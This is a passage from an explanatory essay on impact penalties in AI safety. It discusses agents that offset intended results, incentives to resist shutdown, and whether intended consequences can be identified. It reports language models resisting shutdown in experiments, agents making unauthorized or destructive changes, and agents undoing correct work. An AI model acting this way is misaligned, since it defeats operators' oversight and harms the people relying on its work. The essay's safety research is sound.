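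This reply depends on setting the reward only slightly above the minimum, which requires a good estimate of the penalty. The usual way to find the penalty's weight, λ, is to start high and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

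Some later designs never let the task reward outweigh the impact penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores, weighted so that a gain on a lower-ranked score can't make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one, and low impact ranks above the task. But Krakovna's proposal needs the task reward to outweigh the penalty for wanted effects. Under Nayebi's ranking, an agent that could cure a disease only by lowering its low-impact score would not cure it, however large the reward for fewer deaths.

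*RLVP* (2026) instead trains agents with a reward for the outcome and penalties only for specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. It warns against penalizing a lack of progress, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. These penalties don't apply to a fall in deaths, so they give the agent no reason to cancel it. But the designer must identify the forbidden actions in advance, and impact penalties were meant to make that unnecessary.

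### Tasks that never finish

Lindner and colleagues also objected that many tasks have no finished state. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the plant's output. Production never finishes, so it is unclear which state the designer should reward the agent for preserving.

For some of these tasks, the designer can reward the condition that the output is supposed to maintain. Suppose an agent runs a medicine factory and gets a reward of 1 for every dose it ships. Each good dose leads to a recovery, which adds 0.4 to the penalty. The agent can prevent the recovery by spoiling the dose in transit, which adds only 0.1. It therefore scores 0.6 for a good dose and 0.9 for a spoiled one. If the designer gives the reward only when a patient gets better, a good dose still scores 0.6, but a spoiled one scores −0.1.

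Rewarding each recovery would bring back the problem of the vase that the agent kept pushing on and off the belt, because the agent could make people ill and cure them again. The designer could avoid this by rewarding each day that people are well, but that works only when someone can name the condition that matters. A research assistant or a general household robot serves many purposes that change from day to day, and each purpose would need its own reward. Restarting the baseline doesn't help much either, since a factory rewarded for every dose would restart it almost continuously.

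### A reason to resist shutdown

The remaining objection is that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to stay switched on. With rewards for both the absence of disease and the fall in deaths, the agent earns 10 a year after subtracting the penalty. If both rewards and penalties stop when someone switches it off, it loses 70 by being shut down after three years. With a one-time reward, it would receive only further penalties after delivering the cure.

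Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, analysed a related incentive. If an agent gives enough weight to later rewards, a state it can keep returning to can be worth more than shutdown, because it can collect the reward each time. They showed that in some new situations, most of the goals consistent with an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that their argument treats all those goals as equally likely, although training usually teaches agents something about unfamiliar situations. This is a reasonable criticism of the general result, but the incentive remains here because the designer has chosen a reward that continues.

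Even under a one-time reward, an agent that hasn't finished its task may resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A state-based reward extends this kind of incentive past the end of the task.

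The designer can reduce the incentive by rewarding the task separately from the protection of its results. This is a deduction from the cure example, not a published proposal. Suppose the agent receives 100 on delivery and then 5 a year while fewer people die. The annual reward equals the annual penalty, so the agent scores 100 if it leaves the death rate alone and 90 if it cancels the fall. Once it has delivered the cure, it gains nothing by staying on. An annual reward between 4 and 5 would also prevent cancelling, though the agent would then slightly prefer to be off. A reward above 5 would give it a reason to stay on, so this solution again depends on a good estimate of the penalty.

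Thorstad describes another approach, in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in gridworlds to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In the cure example, an agent that runs for n years scores 10n if it leaves the death rate alone and 10n − 10 if it cancels the fall in the death rate. It therefore leaves the death rate alone however long the run is, and has no reason to make the run longer.

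However, such an agent also won't prefer a longer run when people would want one. In Thorstad's example, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five. An agent trained this way chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer run offers. Similarly, if a cure took eight years to develop, the agent would be no more inclined to work for eight years than for three. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the method treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain. The paper instead proposes a change that designers can apply to any goal to make the agent accept shutdown and updates.

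Designers can also rank obedience above the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does this with two layers, so that the agent considers its task only when its options are equally good with respect to shutdown. Nayebi ranks deference to people and access to the off switch highest among the five scores and limits the task reward. He proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for a person's decision and leaves the switch working. For longer runs with imperfectly learned scores, he proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Ranking suits shutdown better than impact because curing a disease necessarily changes the world but doesn't prevent the agent from remaining ready to stop.

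## Can a rule pick out the intended consequences without knowing human values?

Nobody has published a rule that reliably picks out the intended consequences without knowing human values, and several researchers doubt that anyone can. With such a rule, a designer could exempt those consequences from the penalty without listing what people value. A designer who instead rewards wanted consequences one at a time will miss some, and the agent may gain by cancelling those.

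On Arbital, Yudkowsky listed consequences on which to test candidate rules. A good rule should exempt some of them from the impact penalty and count the others in full.

| Request | Consequence | Should the penalty count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cure cancer | Patients notice that they are well | No |
| Cure cancer | Hospital incomes fall | No |
| Cure cancer | World population rises above its default level | No |
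| Paint cars pink, using ordinary paint | People gasp and ask what happened to their cars | No |
| Help protect the world from hostile AI | A catastrophe becomes less likely | No |
| Shut down a nuclear power plant | Radioactivity escapes | Yes |
| Paint cars pink, using nanomachines | The machines go on copying themselves and eat bystanders | Yes |

Size doesn't separate the effects an agent should allow from those it should prevent, since a rise in world population changes far more than a leak at one power plant. The requester's aims don't separate them either. Curing cancer would cut hospital incomes, which isn't why anyone wants a cure, but an agent that kept those incomes up would probably have to keep people ill. A rule therefore has to exempt some effects that nobody requested from the penalty.

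People can sort the list easily because they can see which changes are acceptable and which are harmful. Yudkowsky pointed out that this boundary depends on values. If the agent has to learn the boundary, the designer loses the simplicity that made "low impact" look easier to define than "low harm". He therefore looked for a distinction that doesn't refer to good or bad.

### Exempting whatever the finished task causes

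One candidate rule exempts every further effect of the finished task. Lindner and colleagues gave a more exact version using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects, called its children. When the task is to reach a goal state, their proposed baseline stops the agent from interfering with the children of that state but lets it offset anything else.

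This rule works well on several earlier examples. On the trip to the shop, the vase breaks because the door is open, not because the agent has reached the shop, so the agent may close the door. When the agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt, the vase's survival is a direct effect of the goal state, so the agent must not undo it. In the cancer example, the agent would gain nothing by cancelling the fall in deaths or by building a lethal cure from the start.

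However, the result depends on how someone draws the graph. Suppose one arrow runs from the cure to fewer deaths and another from fewer deaths to a larger population. Only the fall in deaths is a child of the cure, so the agent could still gain by holding the population down, perhaps by making people have fewer babies. The obvious remedy is to protect all the descendants of the goal state, meaning everything that can be reached from it by following arrows.

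But the descendants can include harms. Suppose an agent shuts down a nuclear plant whose cooling pumps run on the plant's own electricity. The pumps lose power, the fuel overheats and radioactivity escapes. The leak follows from the plant being off, just as better health follows from a cure, so the penalty would not count it. Taken literally, the rule would even forbid the agent from restarting the pumps, since that would interfere with a consequence of the task.

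Yudkowsky's counterexample was a car painted with self-replicating pink nanomachines. Once the car is pink, the rule exempts the copying that follows, because it is an effect of the finished task. This exemption could make nanomachines the agent's preferred method. If asked to paint every car in a city, the agent could coat one car, let the machines spread to the rest, and face no penalty for anything they did after the last car turned pink.

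A defender of the rule could split the goal state into two nodes, one for the car's colour and one for the material on its surface. The owner's surprise follows from the colour and the copying follows from the material, so protecting only the effects of the colour handles both correctly. But this doesn't help with the leak, which follows from what the requester asked for. Splitting can also leave benefits unprotected. If the pink paint stops rust, that effect comes from the material, and the agent may gain by cancelling it. Whoever draws the graph must decide which features of the result belong to the task, which requires some knowledge of what the requester wanted.

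The causal version also needs a goal state, which continuing tasks such as running a chemical plant don't have. Lindner and colleagues left such tasks as an open problem and suggested starting with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's actions and rewards. Tom Everitt and colleagues have used these diagrams to find which variables an agent would benefit from observing or changing, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. This analysis could reveal an incentive to offset, but it doesn't identify which changes people would welcome.

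### Exempting what most methods have in common

Yudkowsky also considered exempting effects that most ways of doing a task share and penalizing only the unusual ones. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, but very few lead to machines that eat bystanders.

Suppose there are ten ways to paint a car, and the rule exempts any consequence that more than half of them produce. Seven use solvent-based paints, two of which also prevent rust. The eighth uses water-based paint. The ninth uses the same water-based paint, but the agent then tampers with the owner's eyesight so that the car looks unchanged. The tenth uses pink nanomachines.

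| Consequence | Ways that produce it | Treatment under the rule | Would the owner welcome or accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner notices the new colour | 9 | Exempt | Yes |
| Solvent fumes drift into nearby houses | 7 | Exempt | No |
| The car stops rusting | 2 | Counted | Yes |
| The owner's eyesight changes | 1 | Counted | No |
| Machines go on copying themselves | 1 | Counted | No |

The rule sorts both of Yudkowsky's car examples correctly, catches the tampering, and handles the cancer cure well. Almost any real cure lets patients notice that they are well, lowers hospital incomes and raises the population, so the rule exempts these effects. It misjudges the fumes, which are normal but unwelcome, and the rust protection, which is welcome but rare.

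The nuclear plant is a harder case. Yudkowsky objected that people would want an agent to err on the side of preventing a leak, not to aim for the typical consequences of closing a plant. Suppose that eight of ten ways to close an old plant release 5 units of radioactivity, while two careful ways release none. If the rule exempts releases of up to 5 units, the agent has no reason to choose a careful method and will choose a leaky one whenever it is slightly quicker. If the rule instead penalizes any distance from the typical result, a clean closure is penalized for being 5 units away, and the agent can reduce its penalty by releasing radioactivity.

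The designer could decide that less than the typical amount is always acceptable. This works for radioactivity but not for the cancer cure, where the typical result is a large fall in deaths and a smaller fall means the cure has partly failed. To set the right direction for each variable, the designer has to know whether people want more or less of the change.

It is also unclear how to count the "ways". The tenth way of painting the car covers many possible machines. If an engineer lists 31 slightly different designs separately, there are 40 ways, and 31 of them produce machines that copy themselves. Copying is then typical, so the rule exempts it. Solvent fumes come from only 7 of the 40 ways, so the rule no longer exempts them. Both verdicts have reversed, although nothing about the car or the paints has changed.

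Yudkowsky asked what rigorous measure would make "most" ways of doing a task harmless, and whether that measure would cause further problems. A designer might weight each way by how often people use it, which would give nanomachines almost no weight. But people's habits reflect their values, and there are no habits for a task nobody has done. The designer could instead give more weight to ways with shorter instructions. That requires no data about people, but it could favor "build one machine that copies itself", which may be shorter than a plan for painting every car in a city.

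### The case against a value-free rule

In the March 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah doubted that any impact measure could be objective, safe and useful at once. He called a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophe, and useful if it still lets the AI do useful work. He thought researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and would eventually have to face a strong trade-off with usefulness.

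A simple case shows how the three can conflict. Suppose a drug saves 1,000 lives a year and a pollutant kills 1,000 people a year. A measure based only on the size of the change in total deaths penalizes both equally. A λ high enough to stop an agent from releasing the pollutant for a given reward will also stop the agent from releasing the drug for that reward, unless the agent can cancel the benefit. The designer can solve this by penalizing lives lost more than lives saved, but the measure is then no longer objective.

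Shah expected this trade-off but didn't prove it. Stuart Armstrong had a more formal argument, which Shah summarized in the same issue. Armstrong argued that any definition of low impact classifies some policies as safe, but those policies will always be catastrophic under some set of preferences. The designer therefore has to specify the preferences, or at least the range of preferences, for which the policies should be safe.

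Shah found this similar to his own objection, but noted that Armstrong was considering every possible set of preferences, while Shah was thinking of things that agents might naturally want. This difference matters because an impact measure only has to suit people, who agree about many harms, and not a being that would rather see the world end than see a pink car. The designer still needs some information about human preferences, but Armstrong's argument doesn't show how much.

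In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started in April 2019, Daniel Filan argued that an impact measure can separate an action's chaotic effects, such as changes in the weather, from the effects that matter only if it describes the world in nearly the same terms that people use to value it. He thought that finding this description might take as much human input as teaching the agent values, and that afterwards "one could just do value learning". He called this more of an impression than a belief.

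Krakovna raised a similar concern in the same discussion. She expected that in the real world, a version of attainable utility with random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Random goals did work in the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, but those contain only a few objects, most of which matter to the test. By choosing these objects, the designers had already done much of the work of separating what matters from what doesn't, which a real-world measure would have to do itself.

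In her 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna largely agreed with Shah and said that an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody may care if the water is ordinary, but the spill could be a serious loss if the water is special in some way. The robot can't tell whether the spill matters without knowing something about what people want. Krakovna wasn't sure she liked the example, but she accepted the general point.

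### Preventing catastrophe and sorting side effects

Turner thought the answer depended on what the impact measure was for. In a comment under Vika's 2020 post, he said impact measures have at least two purposes. One is to stop advanced AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale. The other is to penalize ordinary unwanted side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. Turner expected that a clean solution to the power-seeking problem, if one exists, would not require information about what particular things mean to people. He thought designers could also make a lot of progress on ordinary side effects without this information, but would need it for a full solution.

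Power is a better candidate for a value-free measure because the designer can define it by what the agent can do. An agent that seizes a country's electricity supply can better achieve almost any goal, so a measure based on many different goals will detect the change whatever people value. The measure would barely detect whether the agent ran over a cat or a pigeon, because that makes little difference to the agent's abilities.

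Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), examines whether people could build capable agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, without fully solving alignment. Its tests of attainable utility use the same kinds of small simulated world as the earlier papers, so they can't show whether a measure of power would restrain an agent much more capable than people.

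Of the consequences on Yudkowsky's list, a measure of the agent's power would probably register the nanomachines if the agent could direct them. It might miss the radioactive leak, because poisoned land need not change the agent's ability to achieve its goals. It might also miss most of the benefits of a cancer cure, in which case the agent would have little reason to cancel them. An agent with such a penalty could avoid causing the worst outcomes and still cause serious ordinary harm.

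Another commenter, Koen Holtman, thought that even the power problem needed a richer description of the world. In his view, power-seeking becomes catastrophic when parties with different aims interact, so designers need a model that includes the other parties. Turner replied that a minimal design should only need to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself.

In the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai questioned how useful such an AI would be, even if the measure made it safe in Shah's sense. If the measure prevents only catastrophes, the AI may still do a good deal of damage, so people can't safely use it for ordinary goals such as inventing a better widget. They would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of some larger disaster, where they might accept the damage.

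### What is left of the penalty's advantage?

If the sceptics are right, an impact penalty loses much of its advantage over teaching the agent what people value. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, but one releases 10 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 50 tonnes of oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction at every λ above zero. Raising λ far enough closes the plant, but no value of λ makes the controller choose the reaction that releases oxygen.

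The designer could give toxic waste more weight than oxygen, but every such correction adds information about what people value. Attainable utility allows this, because the designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect human concerns. Lindner and colleagues warn that goals covering every possible state are also easy to specify badly, the problem impact penalties were meant to reduce. They add that a value-free penalty discourages unexpected benefits. If the controller found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would give it a reason not to do so.

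Vaniver, another participant in the 2019 discussion, explained the loss by arguing that splitting a hard problem in two helps only if people can solve the parts separately. The difference between side effects and the downstream effects of a goal is hard to specify, so a designer may need to get the goal right before the penalty can work. Vaniver expected impact measures to be part of a finished solution to alignment but doubted that solving them separately would bring that solution closer.

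Krakovna answered that an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to design than a complete account of them. This is the strongest defence of the penalty, because sorting Yudkowsky's list takes much less knowledge than settling every moral question. She also suggested on AXRP that a separate low-impact term might make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret, even if the designer used human preferences to build that term.

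Vika added in the comments under her post that an agent might learn much of what it needed by observing how people have arranged the world, without anyone explaining it. Holtman replied that this would still be a very rich source of information about people. Even a penalty that depended only on whether the owner pressed a "dislike" button would indirectly draw on everything the owner knew about good and bad effects. The designer would have less to write down, but the measure would still depend on human values.

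As a fallback, Yudkowsky suggested on Arbital that people list a small number of permitted effects. For a cancer cure, the list might include patients noticing that they feel healthier, and more people being alive and using resources. The agent would then minimize all other effects, or the impact measure could flag large ones for people to review. This might work for a narrow task, but Yudkowsky warned that an agent planning across several tasks could try to influence what its programmers put on the list.

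He preferred a list of permitted effects to a list of forbidden ones because an agent may gain the ability to affect something that nobody thought to forbid. Leaving an effect off the permitted list is normally the safer mistake, because the penalty still applies to it. But with the initial inaction baseline, the agent can also lower its penalty by cancelling a benefit that is missing from the list. For example, if the list covers health and population but not employment, the agent may lower its penalty by forcing recovered patients out of their jobs.

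## Can the agent infer which consequences the requester wanted?

An agent can often work out what a request was for, and so which consequences to protect, but it still has to decide which of the other consequences to prevent. Someone who asks for a cancer cure wants people to live longer, so an agent guided by that purpose would not restore the old death rate. The same person has probably never thought about how a cure would affect hospital incomes, so the purpose of the request doesn't settle whether the agent should prevent that effect.

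### Defining an intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough for a program to test. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted if their action made no difference to it. In the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They would still have pulled the lever if the one person would survive either way, so they did not intend that person's death.

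The formal test compares an action a with an alternative a′. Write u for the value of the result to whoever is acting, averaged over anything they are unsure about. They intended to affect O if, for some alternative:

u(a′, with O as a would have left it) ≥ u(a)

In other words, if they could have O without the action, they would no longer have a reason to prefer the action. O can include several outcomes, but the test must fail if any of them is removed. This keeps out accidental by-products.

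*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same test. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still have started it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The test also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to operate the espresso machine, because it would skip that step if the coffee were already made.

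Ward and colleagues also corrected a fault in the 2018 definition, which could count an outcome as intended even if the agent couldn't influence it. Their example is a system that recommends videos and scores well when people keep watching. It scores highest when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. By the 2018 definition, the system intends people to watch only in that case, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its action will cause.

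Both papers define the intentions of whoever is acting, so their tests apply to an agent that offsets. The tests distinguish offsetting from an ordinary side effect even when both cause the same number of deaths. Suppose the death rate were going to return to its old level whatever the agent did. An agent that kills people to lower its impact penalty would then have no reason to kill anyone, so when it does kill, it intends to restore the death rate. An agent whose drug contains a lethal impurity would still make the drug, so the deaths it causes are accidental.

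Observers can run a version of this test without knowing the agent's goals, by fixing the outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. Ward and colleagues apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers had trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, which suggests it had not been trying to get the coin.

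### From the agent to the person who asked

Neither paper uses its definition to interpret a request, but the extension is simple. The agent treats the request as the action and not making the request as the alternative. For each consequence, it considers whether the person would still have asked for the cure if something had blocked that consequence. This differs slightly from the original test, which supposes that the person would get the consequence anyway. The two tests agree whenever the total value of the consequences is the sum of their individual values.

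Suppose a cure relieves patients' pain and also lengthens their lives, and the longer lives are worth 50 to the requester. The requester pays 40 for the project. The table shows what the request is worth overall if pain relief is worth 50 or 30.

| Value of pain relief | Nothing blocked | Longer lives blocked | Pain relief blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 | −40 |
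| 30 | 40 | −10 | 10 | −40 |

In the first row, either benefit alone would be enough to justify the request. If the agent blocked only one at a time, it would conclude that the request had no purpose. Testing sets of outcomes solves this. The person would drop the request only if both benefits were blocked, so both count as purposes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the same method for a man who plants a bomb to kill two people, when either death would have been reason enough.

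In the second row, the test finds only one purpose, because the person would drop the request if the cure did not lengthen lives but would keep it if the cure did not relieve pain. Pain relief is still worth 30, yet an agent that protected only the purposes it found could gain by cancelling that relief. The agent would do better to consider whether blocking a consequence makes the request less attractive, even if the person would still make it.

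What the agent infers also depends on which alternative it compares the choice with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. A health minister might choose a cancer cure over a vaccine that would save as many lives. If the agent compared the two projects, it might conclude that the minister wanted only the votes of cancer patients. If it compared the cure with no project, it would also count saving lives among the minister's purposes.

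Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention can also leave out a consequence the requester wanted if another wanted consequence would normally lead to it. They describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job, and who values both. In their simplest model, she intends only the grades, because she would get the job anyway if the grades were guaranteed. Suppose a woman asks for a cure so that her mother will live and see her grandchildren grow up. If surviving would normally let her mother see them grow up, the definition may count only survival as intended. An agent relying on it could keep the mother alive but away from her family. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can repair the student example by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, but a designer has to know which variable is missing. They accept that intentions depend on the model and that people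 may disagree about which model is right.

The test also can't identify benefits that the person didn't foresee. If the cancer cure turned out to prevent dementia too, the person would have asked for the cure even without that effect. Preventing dementia was therefore not a purpose of the request, although almost everyone would want the agent to leave that benefit in place.

### Effects that nobody sought

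The cancer cure and the antibiotic discussed earlier show how much the test leaves undecided.

| Consequence | Would the person still have asked if it were blocked? | What should the agent do? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients live longer | No | Protect it |
| Hospital incomes fall | Yes | Leave it alone |
| Bacteria become resistant to an older antibiotic | Yes | Prevent it, if it can do so safely |

The test gives the same answer for hospital incomes and for resistance, although people would want the agent to prevent only the resistance. Some effects of a request are neither sought by anyone nor harmful, and the agent should not cancel them. Examples include a larger population and most of what recovered patients decide to do with their lives.

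Knowing whether the requester would prefer an effect not to happen doesn't help the agent much. Suppose a hospital director requests the cure. She may well regret the lost income and be glad if something else prevented the loss, but she would be horrified if the agent prevented it by prolonging people's illnesses. The agent therefore needs to know what she would let it do, as well as what she hopes will happen. Even her permission might not be enough, because a less scrupulous director could approve of prolonging the illnesses. A test of the requester's purpose leaves out the patients' interests, which also matter.

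A simple default is that the agent never cancels an effect of a completed task unless someone has authorized the action that cancels it. This protects the whole middle group without requiring the agent to identify its members. However, the agent would also have to ask before cleaning up unexpected damage. The default also doesn't stop the agent from designing a cure that kills patients later, because the agent already has permission to design a cure.

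### Removing the reason to influence an outcome

A designer could try to remove what the agent gains from cancelling results, instead of judging each cancelling action. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) says that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can change its score by influencing that variable. A causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the variable, to its score. An impact penalty adds an arrow to the score from every variable it measures. A penalty meant to stop the agent from disturbing the death rate can therefore give the agent a reason to control it.

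*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove incentives of this kind. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it, as with a person's political beliefs. When the agent evaluates an action, it calculates its reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action. The agent's real actions may still change the delicate part, but the agent gets no reward for doing so.

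In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for taking a long route to an ice cream and 10 for taking a short one. A person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route.

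Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from an agent that tries to keep the delicate part constant, as an impact penalty encourages. They did not apply their method to offsetting, but it can be applied to the earlier cure example, where the agent gains 100 for the cure and loses 50 for the fall in deaths or 10 for cancelling that fall. The designer could treat total deaths as delicate, so that the agent calculates the penalty as if deaths had stayed at the comparison world's level. Alternatively, the designer could remove only the path that runs from the cure to fewer deaths.

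| What the agent does | Ordinary penalty | Ignoring all changes in deaths | Ignoring only the deaths the cure prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures the disease | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Cures it and kills as many people as the cure saves | 90 | 90 | 40 |

Both changes remove the incentive to offset. The first does so by removing all deaths from the penalty, including deaths from a river that the agent poisons while making the drug. The second is much better because the lives saved no longer cancel out the lives taken, so the killings add their full 50 to the penalty. But the calculation also leaves out the lives that the plain cure would save, so if a cure that later killed the patients were slightly easier to make, the agent would choose it. The task reward would still have to depend on survival.

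The designer has to choose which paths to remove. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. The purpose of the request could guide part of that decision by identifying the path from the cure to longer lives. The designer would also have to remove the paths to hospital incomes and the rest of the middle group, while keeping the path to drug resistance.

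Farquhar and colleagues add that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed as a side effect. They tested path-specific objectives on simulated article recommenders and found that they slowed the change in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some change remained even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly points out that treating deliberate influence as a separate problem assumes accidental influence is generally less harmful. Designers use impact penalties because they can't rely on that assumption.

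The calculation is also hard. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone can't supply the numbers, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a learned model can go wrong. In its example, an AI in a mobile game matches new players against opponents with expensive weapons so that the players will buy those weapons. To remove the incentive to manipulate, the designer has the AI predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But a player who loses to someone with a mace both comes to prefer maces and learns how to use one. The AI never sees one change without the other, so it may attribute the sale to the new skill and keep choosing the same opponents.

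The same thing could happen with a cure. Deaths and funerals fall together, so a model trained to predict the penalty from past data might rely on the number of funerals. If the designer calculated the penalty with only deaths held at their old level, the agent would still have a reason to keep the number of funerals from falling.

In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Everitt agreed that an agent may influence a variable even when it has no incentive to control it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses a separate term, impact incentives, for the variables that an agent will affect, whether intentionally or not.

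### Asking the operator

If neither the designer nor the agent can sort the consequences, the operator can. Arbital suggests a fallback in which an impact measure ranks a plan's effects by size for people to review. For the antibiotic, the list might include fewer deaths, lower hospital incomes and more resistant bacteria. The operator would accept the first two and ask the agent to prevent the third.

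If the designer uses an impact measure only to produce this list of effects, the agent has no reason to cancel any of them, because they don't lower its reward. The incentive returns if the designer also rewards short lists or quick approval, since cancelling or hiding an effect would remove it from the list. The list also has to show lives saved and lives taken separately. Otherwise, a cure that later kills its patients would rank near the bottom, because it leaves total deaths unchanged.

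Asking also takes time and can leave tasks unfinished. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this trade-off on office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For three language models, confirming actions with the user reduced the rate of unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A structured preview of each change interfered less with the work, but significantly reduced unauthorized changes for only one of the three models.

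### How far does this apply to language-model agents?

Gridworld agents have no concept of a request or its purpose. A language model can discuss whether someone would still want a cure that didn't lengthen lives, and developers now expect models to use this kind of understanding. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate request from the goal behind it. It also covers standards that users might not think to mention, such as not switching to a different programming language. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

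One of Anthropic's examples is close to a rule for the middle group. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An agent that followed the same rule after curing a disease would tell people that hospital incomes were about to fall and let them decide how to respond. Anthropic also writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", whereas under an inaction baseline an agent can always avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

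The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, but in tests, agents often misjudge what they may do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on 201 tasks, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. A program compared every change an agent made with a list of what the user had authorized. It found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorized change.

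The models did worst when a request was ambiguous. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice had sent two with the same subject. Although instructed to ask in such cases, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. Another group of tasks tested whether agents would do more than the user wanted, such as replying to a customer and also commenting on a related internal ticket. Agents made unauthorized changes in 11.0% of these runs. Classifying some of these changes as unauthorized is debatable, since a considerate assistant might well update the ticket. Human reviewers agreed with the program's classification on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority.

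Developers have also seen more destructive mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a safety document for a coding model, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits while working. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article about a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model tended to assume "actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's simulations was 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5.

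Agents can also undo work they have completed correctly. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents finished, working results and then falsely blamed those results for a later problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent recognized that removing the certificate's settings would disable secure connections, and removed them anyway. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. This behavior outwardly resembles offsetting, as when an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back.

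None of these cases is offsetting, because the experiments don't penalize an agent for the lasting effects of its work. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested had time to reverse a finished task, but they did so in response to a false accusation. In the office tasks, a run ended once the model gave its final response, so it had little opportunity to reverse anything afterwards. Overman and Bayati gave language-model agents a penalty, but it doesn't build up after a success.

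A direct test would need to supply the missing conditions. For example, an agent could repair the faulty checkout page of a simulated online shop and receive its whole reward when the page works. After that, it would keep its access to the site and lose points every hour for any difference in sales from an identical shop whose page was still broken. An agent that followed its score would slow the page down until sales fell, while one that followed the purpose of the repair would leave the page alone. If the agent slowed the page, the experimenters could hold sales at the old level themselves and see whether it stopped.

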